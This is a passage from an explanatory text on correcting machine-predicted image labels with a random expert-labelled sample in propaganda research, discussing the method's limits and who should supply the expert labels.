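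The researcher doesn't have to know how the model's errors differ between groups, because experts label a random sample of the images. Better predictions make the results more precise. But the method corrects averages and regressions, not individual labels, so it can't help a platform decide which images to remove.

The method also relies on accurate expert labels, which are hard to get for propaganda because people often disagree about it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) ranks the people who label content by how much the company trusts them. The experts who write the policies come first, then the highly trained specialists who label the reference sets, then ordinary reviewers. A research team could have the people who wrote its guidelines label the correction sample, although their shared view of propaganda might differ from other people's. *Design-Based Supervised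 Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human labels that contain errors.
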